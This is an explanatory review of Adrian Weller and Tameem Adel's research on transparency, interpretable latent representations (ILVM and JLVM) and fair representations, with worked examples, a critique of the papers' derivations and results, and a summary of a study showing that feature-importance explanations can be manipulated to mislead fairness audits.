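# Adrian Weller and Tameem Adel's Work on Interpretable and Fair Representations

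## What Weller wanted transparency for, and the ideas the papers use

Adrian Weller and Tameem Adel are machine-learning researchers who worked together on two related problems: how to make a neural network's internal description of its data readable to people, and how to keep race or gender out of that description. A neural network is a program that learns its many internal settings from examples. In 2018, Adel, Zoubin Ghahramani and Weller addressed readability in *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models*, which presents two methods. The Interpretable Lens Variable Model (ILVM) attaches to a model that is already trained, while the Jointly Learnt Variable Model (JLVM) is trained for data fitting and readability together. In 2019, the same three and Isabel Valera published *One-Network Adversarial Fairness*. Its method, the fair adversarial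 discriminative model (FAD), aims to remove information about race or gender from the numbers a classifier uses internally to sort inputs into classes. Weller is a Director of Research in Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge, according to his profile page at the university's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA).

Before either paper, Weller had written an essay on what transparency is good for and whom it serves. The essay is useful for judging both methods, but the half a dozen technical terms they rely on need explaining first.

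### The terms, on one small image

A *representation* is a list of numbers that a model computes internally from an input and uses to produce its output. For example, a computer stores a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten 3 as 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A network that reads digits turns these into a shorter list, say of ten numbers, and works out its answer from that list.

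A model can treat the ten entries as hidden variables, which nobody measured and the model has to infer from the pixels. The *latent space* is the space of all values that these learned variables can take. Here it has ten dimensions, and our 3 is one point in it.

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) learns a latent space without labels. Its encoder compresses the image into a mean and a spread for each of the ten variables. The model draws a value from each of these ranges, and its decoder tries to rebuild the image from the ten values. Training maximises

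$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $x$ is the image, $z$ the ten latent variables, $q$ the encoder's distribution and $p(x|z)$ the decoder's. The expectation rewards good rebuilding. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) charges the encoder for straying from a simple fixed distribution $p(z)$, usually a bell curve around zero in every dimension.

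Nothing in this formula has to do with human concepts. If the whole latent space is rotated and the decoder undoes the rotation, the same images come out and the bell-shaped $p(z)$ is unchanged. So there is no reason to expect one variable, such as the fourth, to represent stroke thickness, which may be spread over all ten. To tie thickness to one variable, somebody has to supply *side information*, which means labels for attributes that people understand, such as digit thickness, known for only some of the examples.

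*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A|B),$$

with $H$ the uncertainty in bits. If half the digits are thick and half thin, thickness carries one bit of uncertainty. A latent variable that settles the matter every time has one bit of mutual information with thickness, and an unrelated one has zero. One that splits the digits evenly and points to the right answer nine times in ten, for thick and thin digits alike, has about 0.53 bits.

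Suppose the 3 comes from a handwritten job application, and a program uses the writing to score the applicant. The writer's gender is then a *sensitive attribute*, a characteristic, like race, that decisions should not depend on. The pixels don't record gender directly, but if men and women in the data differ in how hard they press the pen, thickness has mutual information with gender. A representation that captures thickness then also captures some information about gender.

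### Eight kinds of transparency

Machine-learning researchers tend to feel that transparency, like fairness, is important and good, and to mean different things by it. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, a paper for a workshop in Sydney, tried to separate the meanings by asking who wants an explanation and why. The essay distinguishes the developer who builds a system, the deployer who owns it and releases it, and the user. Its list has eight entries:

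1. A developer wants to see what works well or badly, and why, in order to debug or improve the system.
2. A user wants a general sense of what the system does, enough to predict it in unforeseen circumstances and to build trust in it.
3. Society at large wants to grow comfortable with the system's strengths and limits, and to get over a reasonable fear of the unknown.
4. A user wants to know why one particular decision came out as it did, so as to check it and if need be challenge it. Credit approval and criminal sentencing are the examples.
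5. An expert, perhaps a regulator, wants to audit a trail of decisions in detail, for instance after an autonomous car has crashed, and to settle who is liable.
6. Somebody has to monitor the system and test it against safety standards.
7. A deployer wants the user to feel comfortable with a decision and keep using the system.
8. A deployer wants the user to do something, such as buy the product that Amazon has just recommended.

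Weller published the extended version as a book chapter in 2019, retitled *Transparency: Motivations and Challenges*. The list is unchanged in order and wording. Weller added more discussion of economics, a reminder that how and by whom the data was gathered can matter as much as the algorithm, and a sentence that cites the 2018 paper with Adel among attempts to find interpretable representations "to help understand how an algorithm works". Weller did not assign those attempts to any of the eight purposes, but a developer's debugging looks like the nearest fit, since reading a latent space takes some technical training.

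For the last two entries, the *audience* of the explanation is the user, while the *beneficiary* is the deployer. Weller regards that split as a reason for suspicion, and illustrates it with a study that the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues published in 1978. Researchers tried to jump the line at a busy library copy machine. 60% of people let them in when they gave no reason, 94% when they said they were in a rush, and 93% when they said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. A deployer could soothe users with equally empty explanations. The 93% figure does not apply directly to a decision such as a loan refusal, because the person refused will presumably scrutinise the reason more than someone asked for a small favour. But users' reports that an explanation satisfied them are still weak evidence that it told them anything.

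In Weller's view, the other six purposes broadly benefit society, provided the explanations are *faithful*, meaning that they convey a true understanding without hiding important details. Weller compares this to the courtroom oath to tell the whole truth, but concedes that the notion is hard to pin down and that a more faithful explanation may be harder to follow. The definition also fits awkwardly with Weller's warning that a deployer may pick, out of many faithful explanations, the one that serves its own goals. If the omitted explanations mattered, the chosen one hid something important and so was not faithful. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) handle this more neatly in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*. Their ideal includes honesty, which they define as truth, as much completeness as necessary, and no intent to deceive by those who build or own the system, so a slanted selection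 fails because of the intent behind it.

Weller calls testing for faithfulness an open problem and recommends working on one context at a time. The essay's example is a classifier that labels a photograph "beagle", and a second program that cuts out the part of the photograph responsible for the label. Whether the cut-out should include the dog's legs depends on what the classifier in fact used, so comparing it with what a person finds relevant does not help. For human understanding, Weller cites a test from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in which people predict the system's output for given inputs. He also suggests testing whether the explanation improves someone's performance at a task, which is much easier to measure than understanding. For example, "try to control the center" helps a beginner play better chess.

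### Who gets the explanations

The list describes what people could want from transparency. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), which Weller co-wrote, examines what organisations do with it. The paper draws on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and they talked about what they hoped to get from them. The other thirty or so, from about twenty companies and non-profits, spoke for half an hour to two hours about how their organisations used explanations, for whom, and how they judged the results.

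The explanations were mostly for the engineers themselves. Machine-learning engineers were the audience in five of the eight deployments that the paper lists in detail, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators were the audience in the other three. The most common technique by far was feature importance, which scores how much each input contributed to one decision. One firm that serves lenders could produce statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age", and hoped one day to show them to applicants. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the computation was too slow, and the customers it identified were largely outliers who influenced everybody's premium.

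Interviewees had reasons for not sharing explanations outside their organisations. Some explanations could leak private data. Explanations also often clashed with the judgment of domain experts, which organisations still treat as the ground truth, partly because models pick up correlations that aren't causal. One company that analyses video of drivers had a detector for raised cheeks that relied on the mouth, because cheeks rise when people smile. Bhatt and colleagues remark that this company could see which factors drive its classifications if it had guarantees that its model kept the underlying factors of the data separate, and they cite the 2018 paper by Adel, Ghahramani and Weller. The methods in that paper address this need, but it is a developer's need, and none of the interviewees had deployed any technique that explains a model as a whole rather than single decisions.

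Most of the organisations in the larger group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice, so the sample probably leans towards firms that care about the subject. If even these rarely showed explanations to the people affected, others are unlikely to have done better. The authors advise identifying who will consume the explanation, asking those people what they need to understand, trust or contest a prediction, and finding out whether they mean to read it once or send corrections back to the model. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020), also co-written by Weller, reports on a closed, day-long follow-up workshop where academics, industry experts, lawyers and policymakers tried to agree on a shared language. The point about audience is now widely accepted. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating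 language models, defines transparency as a relation between information and its audience, and concludes that no single view of a model's reliability can serve everyone.

### Transparency as a means, and its costs

Weller argues that people who call transparency essential for autonomous cars, as many do, mainly want safety, and that engineers might do more good by working on safety directly than by pursuing an extremely transparent understanding of the cars. Society may well accept tests like those for aircraft autopilots. If a car passes them and accidents are extremely rare in practice, it may make sense to go ahead without full transparency. Weller borrows Einstein's phrase about "perfection of means and confusion of goals".

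The best reply is an example in the same essay. A classifier could reliably tell wolves from huskies on its test images, but an explanation showed that it might be relying on the snow in the background. Weller asks for rare accidents in practice as well as good test results, which partly addresses the problem, but evidence about accidents arrives only once the cars are on the road. Transparency is therefore still useful as a means wherever the tests might have the same gaps as the training data.

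Transparency can also do harm when everything disclosed is true. Weller's example is a road network from the mathematician Frank Kelly, a case of Braess' paradox. Six cars drive from a start to a finish, through either town U or town V. The roads from the start to U and from V to the finish each take $10x$ time units, where $x$ is the number of cars on that road. The roads from the start to V and from U to the finish each take $x+50$. Three cars go each way, so each trip takes $30+53=83$ time units.

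Now the drivers learn of a road from U to V that takes $x+10$. One driver on the U route tries it and spends $30$ reaching U, $11$ crossing to V, and $40$ on the road from V to the finish, which now carries four cars. The total is $81$, two less than before. But the three drivers who go directly to V now need $53+40=93$, so one of them switches to the new road as well, for $40+12+40=92$. Two cars now use each of the three routes and nobody can gain by changing, but every route takes $92$, so giving all the drivers accurate information has made each trip nine units longer.

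In the 2019 version, Weller also adjusts the delays slightly, so that those on the two $10x$ roads stay flat for flows just above three. Telling only a small privileged group about the road then leaves everyone better off, that group most of all, while telling everyone leaves everyone worse off. Weller leaves policymakers to decide whether equal suffering is preferable. The paradox depends on congestion, where one person's choice delays others. It is an argument against assuming that disclosure to everyone is harmless by default, but not against explaining individual decisions, because an applicant who learns why a bank refused a loan delays nobody.

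Weller also mentions simpler problems with disclosure. People can game rules they can read, and because a machine-learning system consists of both algorithms and data, publishing one without the other may reveal little. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) concludes that transparency lets users adapt a language model cheaply but may make it less secure, and that it does not remove the need to trust the developer the way open-source code can for ordinary software.

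### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

A common way to avoid discrimination is to delete race or gender from the data before training. Weller accepts the objection that other features may predict the deleted one with high confidence, so a model can reconstruct it. In the handwriting example, deleting the gender column leaves the pen strokes unchanged. Weller still has some sympathy for hiding such attributes, and points to simulations by Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod in which nearly all agents who can see each other's tribe end up cooperating with their own and cheating the rest. The 2019 version adds that there is no general answer to whether hiding or revealing sensitive attributes gives better outcomes. FAD, the fairness method from the same year, works on the representation, where the reconstruction would take place, instead of the input column.

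*You Shouldn't Trust Me* (Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020), with Weller as senior author, shows that checking whether a model uses gender can badly mislead an auditor. It begins with five imaginary people, one young and four mature, and a model whose output ignores age. Every mature person who deserves a good outcome gets one. The young person also deserves one but doesn't get it, because of another feature. An explanation would give age an importance of zero, even though the success rate among the deserving is 0% for the young and 100% for the mature.

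They then retrained trained networks to make a sensitive feature look unimportant, and checked the result with six popular explanation methods on four datasets covering income, credit, bank marketing and criminal risk (the COMPAS data). The retraining lowered the feature's apparent importance under all six methods, including for people who were not in the training data. In the income data, SHAP, a widely used method, ranked gender among the five most important features for about 3,800 people before the retraining and for almost none after it. The retrained networks were still more accurate than networks for which the feature was held constant, which suggests that they still used it.

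Unfairness on six standard measures changed unpredictably, rising for some features, falling for others and sometimes hardly changing. The title's reference to concealed unfairness therefore slightly overstates the results, which show that an importance score isn't a reliable guide to whether a model is fair or unfair. "Little change in accuracy" is also a generous description, since average test accuracy fell by between 2.2 and 5.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset and feature, and between 7% and 19% of predictions changed. Anyone who had the original model would notice these changes, but the case that matters for regulation is an outside auditor who sees only the altered model and would not notice them.

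*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) proposes a repair that divides a measure of the model's unfairness, rather than its prediction, among the input features. The shares must add up to the total, so the total stays visible even if someone shifts blame from one feature to another. The auditor has to choose the measure of unfairness first, and Dimanov and colleagues note that a model typically cannot satisfy many such measures at once.

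## How the 2018 methods make a representation interpretable

Importance scores probe a model from outside, and Dimanov and colleagues showed that they can be badly misleading. The 2018 methods work on the representation itself, so they need a criterion for when it is interpretable. In *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models*, Adel, Ghahramani and Weller (2018) define interpretability as "a simple relationship to something we can understand". Here, "something we can understand" is an attribute given as side information, $s$, and a "simple relationship" is a linear one, meaning that a weighted sum of the latent variables should predict the attribute. For example, if digits get steadily thicker along one direction in the latent space, the space is interpretable with respect to thickness.

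Researchers can train a model to meet this definition and measure how well it does, which most definitions of interpretability don't allow. But the definition is narrow. It covers only labeled attributes, and a linear link to thickness shows that the representation contains information about thickness, not that a digit classifier uses it.

ILVM suits a model that is too expensive to retrain, because it needs only the model's representation $z$ and labels for some of the examples. The procedure is the same whether $z$ is the latent space of a VAE or a hidden layer of a classifier. Training a JLVM from scratch takes more computation, but ILVM can only rearrange the information already in $z$. If the old model discarded the colour saturation of its images, no transformation of $z$ can recover it, whereas JLVM can still learn it from the pixels.

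### ILVM: from z to z*

ILVM looks for a second representation, $z^*$, with as many entries as $z$, from which a linear formula can read $s$. It gets there with a *normalizing flow*, a chain of invertible functions that reshapes a probability distribution. Adel and colleagues use planar flows, a type from Rezende and Mohamed (2015), in *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows*. One step is

$$f(z) = z + u\,h(w\cdot z + b),$$

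where $u$ and $w$ are vectors as long as $z$, $b$ is a number, and $h$ is a smooth curved function such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The step boils $z$ down to the single number $w\cdot z+b$, bends it with $h$, and shifts the point along $u$ by the result. Every point moves along the same direction, so one step can't do much. As the review *Normalizing Flows* (2019) points out, an expressive flow needs many planar steps stacked on each other. ILVM applies $T$ of them in a row.

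A flow stretches some regions of the space, which lowers the probability density there, and squeezes others, which raises it. The Jacobian determinant gives the factor by which a step changes volume around a point. For a planar step it is $1+h'(w\cdot z+b)\,u\cdot w$, where $h'$ is the slope of $h$. Planar flows are attractive because the time needed to compute this determinant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while for an arbitrary function it grows with the cube of that number.

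Training assumes that $z^*$ generated both $z$ and $s$. It maximises a lower bound on $\log p(z,s)$, the log of the probability that the model gives to the observed representation and its label together. The bound is the average, over random starting points $z_0$, of

$$\log p(z^*) + \log p_\theta(z|z^*) + \log p_\psi(s|z^*) - \log q_0(z_0|z,s) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\left|\det\frac{dz_t}{dz_{t-1}}\right|.$$

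The five terms do the following:

- $\log p(z^*)$ favours values of $z^*$ that are likely under a simple fixed distribution, as in an ordinary VAE.
- $\log p_\theta(z|z^*)$ rewards a $z^*$ from which a decoder can rebuild $z$.
- $\log p_\psi(s|z^*)$ rewards a $z^*$ that predicts the label, and it may use $z^*$ only through the weighted sum $\psi_0+\psi_1z^*_1+\dots+\psi_kz^*_k$. This is the only term in which human concepts appear.
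- $-\log q_0(z_0|z,s)$ rewards spread in the starting point, which a recognition network (the counterpart of a VAE's encoder) supplies. It keeps the network from settling on one value with too much confidence.
- The sum of log determinants charges the flow for squeezing. Without it, the flow could raise the first term at no cost by pulling every point towards the peak of $p(z^*)$.

The printed version of this bound lacks the log in front of $q_0$, evidently a slip, since the line before it has one.

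As with the VAE, rotating the latent space does not change the bound if the decoder and the weights $\psi$ undo the rotation. The bound therefore requires only that each attribute be readable along some direction in the latent space. Making an attribute readable from a single coordinate requires restricting its sum to one variable. Adel and colleagues used one dimension per attribute in their experiments for simplicity, but mention that the method allows more.

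Most examples have no label. For these, ILVM treats $s$ as another hidden variable, as in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma, Rezende and colleagues, 2014). If the model gives an unlabelled digit an 80% chance of being thick, the bound for that digit is 0.8 times its bound with the label "thick", plus 0.2 times its bound with "thin", plus the uncertainty of the guess. In Kingma and colleagues' version, the part of the network that guesses labels would have learned only from the unlabelled examples, so they added a penalty for wrong guesses on the labelled ones. ILVM's bound has no such penalty, and an implementation that guesses $s$ directly from $z$ probably needs one.

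### One flow step by hand

Take two latent variables with $z=(1,0)$, and one step with $h=\tanh$, $u=(0.5,1)$, $w=(1,0)$ and $b=0$. Then $w\cdot z+b=1$ and $\tanh(1)=0.762$, so

$$z^* = (1,0)+0.762\times(0.5,1) = (1.381,\;0.762).$$

The slope of tanh at 1 is $1-0.762^2=0.420$, and $u\cdot w=0.5$, so the determinant is $1+0.420\times0.5=1.21$. The step stretches the area around this point by 21%.

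If thickness follows $s=z_2+\tanh(z_1)$, no weighted sum of $z_1$ and $z_2$ can match it, because raising $z_1$ from 0 to 1 adds 0.76 to the thickness while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.20. But the second coordinate of $z^*$ equals $z_2+\tanh(z_1)$, so $s$ is $z^*_2$. The flow now handles the nonlinearity, which leaves a linear link between representation and attribute. In this example, $u$, $w$ and $b$ were chosen to fit the attribute. In practice training has to find them, and an attribute that curves in several directions takes several steps.

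To get $z$ back, we first solve $a+0.5\tanh(a)=1.381$ for its first coordinate, $a$. No formula gives $a$, but the left side always rises with $a$, so there is exactly one solution and a numerical search will find it. Newton's method, started at 1.381, gives 0.985 and then 1.000. The second coordinate is then $0.762-\tanh(1)=0$.

The same trick works for any planar step that has an inverse. The only unknown is the number $w\cdot z$, and once that is known, subtracting the shift gives $z$. For $h=\tanh$, Rezende and Mohamed prove that an inverse exists whenever $w\cdot u\ge-1$, and they adjust $u$ during training to satisfy this condition. If $u$ is instead $(-2,1)$, so that $w\cdot u=-2$, the points $(0,\,0.9575)$ and $(1.915,\,0)$ both map to $(0,\,0.9575)$, and $z$ cannot be recovered from that output. Adel and colleagues call their flow invertible but do not state this condition, so anyone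 implementing ILVM has to add it.

### Does "no loss in accuracy" hold?

The paper's abstract claims an interpretable representation "with no loss in accuracy". The argument is that $z$ can always be recovered from $z^*$. Adel (2019) makes the same argument in the lecture slides *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, writing that the transformations are "fully invertible", so interpretability does not conflict with the model's original objective. Whether the argument holds depends on where the flow starts, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Equation 5 applies the flow to $z$ itself, but equations 2 and 3 start from a random $z_0$ drawn from a distribution that depends on $z$. The pseudocode in the appendix draws $z_0$ but then feeds $z$ to the flow.

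Running the flow backwards returns its starting point, which is $z$ in the example but could instead be $z_0$. Suppose the draw for $z=(1,0)$ is $z_0=(1.2,-0.1)$. The flow maps this to $(1.617,\,0.734)$, and the inverse maps that back to $(1.2,-0.1)$. The decoder $p_\theta(z|z^*)$ then has to estimate the original $z$, and its estimate will generally be off.

Exact recovery also requires the same flow for every example. In the paper, the recognition network computes the flow's parameters from $z$ (and $s$), which can break the guarantee even when each flow is invertible. For each $z$, the network could output a $w$ at right angles to it, $b=1$ and $u=-z/\tanh(1)$. Each of these flows satisfies the invertibility condition, since $w\cdot u=0$, but each sends its own $z$ to the origin, so all the information is lost. Training would not favour such an extreme case, because the decoder could then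 reconstruct nothing, but the mathematics of flows does not rule it out.

The trouble is that the bound needs the random start. If $z$ fixes $z^*$ completely, there is no spread, and the density whose log the bound takes becomes infinite. Someone who wants exact recovery can drop the bound and use the ordinary training formula for flows, given in *Normalizing Flows*, with a term for the label added:

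$$\log p(z,s) = \log p(z^*) + \log\left|\det\frac{dz^*}{dz}\right| + \log p_\psi(s|z^*).$$

This is an equality, so no bound is needed, and the last term drops out for unlabelled examples. *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020) uses a deterministic method, applying an invertible network to the hidden representation itself so that the representation and the network's output correspond one-to-one. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) extends this method by first recovering the variations in the input that the original network discards. It then translates these together with the representation into understandable concepts, without losing information.

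A weaker form of the promise holds whichever way the flow starts, because ILVM doesn't change the trained model, which can still compute with $z$ as accurately as before. Being able to recover $z$ from $z^*$ matters when someone wants to keep only $z^*$, or to edit $z^*$, for example to make a digit thicker, and pass the result back through the original decoder.

Planar flows are awkward for that kind of work. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019), another review, warns that knowing an inverse exists does not mean one can compute it. Inverting a planar flow requires a search for a single number at each step, which is slow but feasible. Coupling flows avoid the search by leaving some coordinates unchanged and using them to determine how the others move. With $u=(0,1)$ in the worked example, the step becomes a coupling flow. It leaves $z_1$ unchanged, $z^*_2$ is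 still $z_2+\tanh(z_1)$, and subtracting $\tanh(z_1)$ is enough to undo it.

### Choosing the next example to label

Labels for $s$ come from people, and people's time is limited. Adel and colleagues therefore add a rule for picking which unlabelled example an expert should look at next. They choose the example $j$ with the highest value of

$$H(s_j) - \mathbb{E}_{z^*}\big[H(s_j|z^*_j)\big].$$

This is the mutual information between the label and the latent variables. It is large when plausible settings of $z^*$ confidently predict different labels.

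Two digits that may be thick or thin can have the same total uncertainty but different scores. For the first digit, every plausible setting of $z^*$ gives "thick" a probability of 0.5. The total uncertainty is 0.693 nats (one bit), and knowing $z^*$ would not reduce it, so the score is 0. For the second digit, half the settings give "thick" a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The average is again 0.5 and the total uncertainty again 0.693 nats, but knowing $z^*$ would reduce it to 0.325, so the score is about 0.37. A rule that picks by total entropy cannot distinguish the two digits, and may well send the expert the first one, whose thickness is so middling that its label is close to random.

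The rule adapts Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, including Ghahramani, proposed in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). They cite demonstrations in which choosing points by total entropy repeatedly selects those near the boundary between classes or in noisy regions. How much this matters depends on how ambiguous the labels are. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It reached 5% error after acquiring 335 images chosen by BALD, 355 chosen by total entropy and 835 chosen at random. Which digit an image shows is rarely ambiguous, so there was little noise for BALD to avoid. Thickness is more a matter of degree, so the choice between BALD and total entropy could matter more there.

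As written, the paper's formula cannot rank examples. Its first term averages over the prior $p(z^*)$, which is the same for every example, and its second averages over $z^*$ given $s$, the label that is missing. The sensible fix is to draw several values of $z^*$ for each example from its own $z$, compute the label probabilities for each draw, and average those. Gal and colleagues estimate BALD in a similar way. BALD is still in use. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) calls it a standard rule and estimates each score from 50 samples.

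The repair works only if $z^*$ is drawn at random. If the flow starts from $z$ itself, as exact recovery requires, each example has only one $z^*$, so there is no disagreement to measure and every score is zero. The original BALD avoids this problem because it measures disagreement between settings of the model's parameters. ILVM could do the same by keeping the flow deterministic and treating the weights $\psi$ as uncertain. This would probably also choose better examples. The whole dataset shares the weights, so a label that narrows them down helps with every example, whereas a label that reveals one digit's position in the latent space may give little information about the next digit. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) objects to BALD in general because learning about parameters is not the same as predicting well on the inputs one cares about, and that objection would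 still apply here.

### JLVM: training for both goals at once

JLVM builds on an idea from Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, which is to compress a signal while keeping what it says about some other quantity of interest. Here the signal is the data $x$ and the quantity of interest is the side information. The method maximises

$$I(z^*,s)-\beta\,I(z^*,x),$$

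where $\beta$ sets the price of information about $x$. One bit about thickness earns 1 from the first term and costs $\beta$ in the second. One bit about slant, if nobody labelled slant, costs $\beta$ and earns nothing. On its own, this objective would strip the representation of everything except the labelled attributes. Adel and colleagues want $z^*$ to describe the data as well, so they add the VAE objective, which rewards rebuilding $x$.

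Neither mutual information is practical to compute exactly, so the derivation replaces both with bounds. For the first, a network $q(s|z^*)$ predicts the label. No prediction can beat the true probabilities on average, which gives

$$I(z^*,s)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(s|z^*)\big]+H(s).$$

The entropy $H(s)$ is a property of the labels, which training cannot change, so it drops out. For the second, $I(z^*,x)$ equals the average KL divergence between the distribution of $z^*$ for one image and its distribution over all images. The overall distribution is hard to calculate. Putting a simpler $q(z^*)$ in its place can only increase the average divergence:

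$$I(z^*,x)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z^*|x)\,\|\,q(z^*)\big)\big].$$

Since the objective subtracts this quantity, overstating it still leaves a valid lower bound. Adding the VAE objective, JLVM maximises the average over the data of

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z^*|x)}[\log p(x|z^*)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z^*|x)\|p(z^*)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z^*|x)\|q(z^*)\big),$$

plus the label term $\mathbb{E}[\log q(s|z^*)]$. The first two parts are the ordinary VAE. The third came from compression, but it has the form of the VAE's own regularization term, the charge for letting $z^*$ depend too closely on each image, with $p$ and $q$ in swapped roles. In the ideal case where the encoder's distributions match the model's, the two charges are equal and add up to $(1+\beta)$ times the usual one. Compressing the data then amounts to turning up a penalty that every VAE already has.

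Much of this perspective on compression and regularization, which Adel and colleagues present as new, had already appeared in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016). That paper derived the same two bounds for classifiers and showed that the VAE is a special case of an unsupervised version with $\beta=1$. The 2018 paper does not cite it. JLVM's own contribution is to combine these ideas with a term for reconstructing $x$, which Alemi and colleagues did not have, and to use attributes people understand in place of class labels.

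That combination also creates a conflict between reconstruction and compression. Reconstructing a digit requires information about its slant, its position and the shape of its loops, and the compression term penalizes every bit of it. Adel and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the two terms "are expected to potentially be in discord". If the compression weight $\beta$ is too high, the representation eventually loses the labelled attributes too. Telling ten equally common digits apart takes at least $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits, and in Alemi and colleagues' experiments on MNIST the error rate rose sharply once $\beta$ passed about 0.01 and the representation held less than that. The threshold won't carry over to JLVM, where the reconstruction term opposes compression, so $\beta$ has to be set separately for each dataset. Adel and colleagues tuned it by cross-validation, trying several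 values and checking each on held-out data. But $\beta$ applies only to the compression term, so a user who would accept blurrier digits in exchange for a cleaner thickness variable has to add a weight to the label term.

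## Checking whether a representation has become interpretable

Both 2018 methods push latent variables towards labelled attributes, so evaluating them requires a measure of how closely the variables match the attributes. An earlier test, published in 2017 with β-VAE (a VAE that puts extra weight on keeping its latent variables independent), needs a simulator that can generate images with chosen attributes. It also fails when the attributes depend on each other. Adel and colleagues wanted a score that works on any labelled test set, including photographs.

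### The score, step by step

Suppose the test images have labels for thickness and for digit identity. For thickness, the procedure is:

1. Compute the latent variables of every test image.
2. Measure the mutual information between thickness and each latent variable, and keep the variable with the most.
3. Predict thickness from that variable alone with a linear classifier, and note the probability it gives to each image's true label.
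4. Add up the logs of these probabilities.

Adel and colleagues did the same for digit identity and added the two sums to get the score. They sorted the attribute values into groups and used a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary between two groups as far as possible from the nearest examples. Platt scaling then turned distances from the boundary into probabilities. They specify a "hard margin", which allows no examples on the wrong side of the boundary. With a single variable, a hard margin is possible only if the groups don't overlap, so the code probably allowed some errors.

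The results table contains percentages, but neither the paper nor its supplement explains how a sum of logs was converted into a percentage. The percentage depends on the conversion. If three images get probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the logs add up to −0.84, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 76%, the ordinary mean is 77%, and the share of images classified correctly is 100%. Readers can therefore use the published percentages to rank methods, but not to learn how often the classifier got thickness right. *Attri-VAE* (2022), which reused the score on medical images, also defines it as a sum of logs.

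The score is based only on the best variable for each attribute, so it can stay high even if the thickness variable also changes with slant, or if a second variable predicts thickness almost as well. *Attri-VAE* therefore added other measures, including modularity, which checks whether a variable is informative about only one attribute, and the mutual information gap, which compares the two most informative variables for an attribute.

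### Results on digits, house numbers and chairs

Adel and colleagues scored their two methods, ILVM and JLVM, and a competing method, InfoGAN, on three image datasets. The attributes were digit identity and thickness for MNIST, lighting and colour saturation for Street View House Numbers (SVHN), and width and azimuth (the direction the chair faces) for 3D Chairs. For ILVM and JLVM, they also reported the log-likelihood of test images, which is higher when a model fits unseen data better.

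| Dataset | ILVM score | JLVM score | InfoGAN score | ILVM log-likelihood | JLVM log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.2 ± 1.3% | 89.8 ± 0.9% | 83.3 ± 1.8% | −110.4 | −111.1 |
| SVHN | 85.7 ± 0.9% | 90.1 ± 1.1% | 83.9 ± 1.3% | −189.5 | −194.8 |
| Chairs | 87.4 ± 1.0% | 89.8 ± 1.5% | 85.2 ± 1.4% | −177 | −183.2 |

ILVM performs better on MNIST, and JLVM performs better on SVHN and Chairs. According to Adel and colleagues, JLVM has the advantage when the data contain too few variations of each object, while ILVM does well when the latent space it starts from is "representative enough". This explanation fits SVHN, which is noisy and rarely shows the same object twice. It fits Chairs less well, since that dataset has 62 views of each of its 1,393 chairs. Training a flexible classifier to predict azimuth from the original $z$ would be a more direct check. If the classifier failed,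 the old VAE had discarded the information, and if it succeeded, the fault would lie with the flow or its training.

JLVM fits the data slightly worse than ILVM on MNIST and clearly worse on the two datasets where its interpretability score is higher. This is the pattern to expect if JLVM trades some fit for interpretability, though three datasets are not many. The log-likelihood table omits the plain VAE, which is needed to test the claim that ILVM involves "no loss". ILVM's figures cannot reveal a loss if they were computed from the unmodified VAE underneath it. If they were instead computed from images reconstructed from $z^*$, a loss is possible, but detecting it would require comparing them with the VAE's own figure.

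The score table also lacks a baseline. Adel and colleagues never scored the VAE's $z$ before applying the lens, so readers can't tell how much of the 95.2% on MNIST is due to ILVM.

The comparison with InfoGAN is also uneven. InfoGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. It sets aside a few input variables and trains the first network so that another network can recover their values from the image. It had no labels for thickness or azimuth. Adel and colleagues object that InfoGAN is not fully unsupervised, because the user must specify those variables in advance, but that is far less help than labelled examples. To compute InfoGAN's score, they treated its own variables as the side information. Taken literally, this means its column measures how well the latent space predicts those variables, not the human labels.

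ILVM and JLVM, by contrast, both train on the quantity that the score measures, the log-probability of a label under a linear predictor. A high score on test images shows that the training worked and carried over to new images, but it is weak evidence that these methods are better than ones with other aims. β-VAE has no score, and the stated reason is that its joint likelihood of latent variables and attributes is infeasible to compute. Yet the four steps above need only labels and latent variables, and β-VAE's encoder supplies the latent variables.

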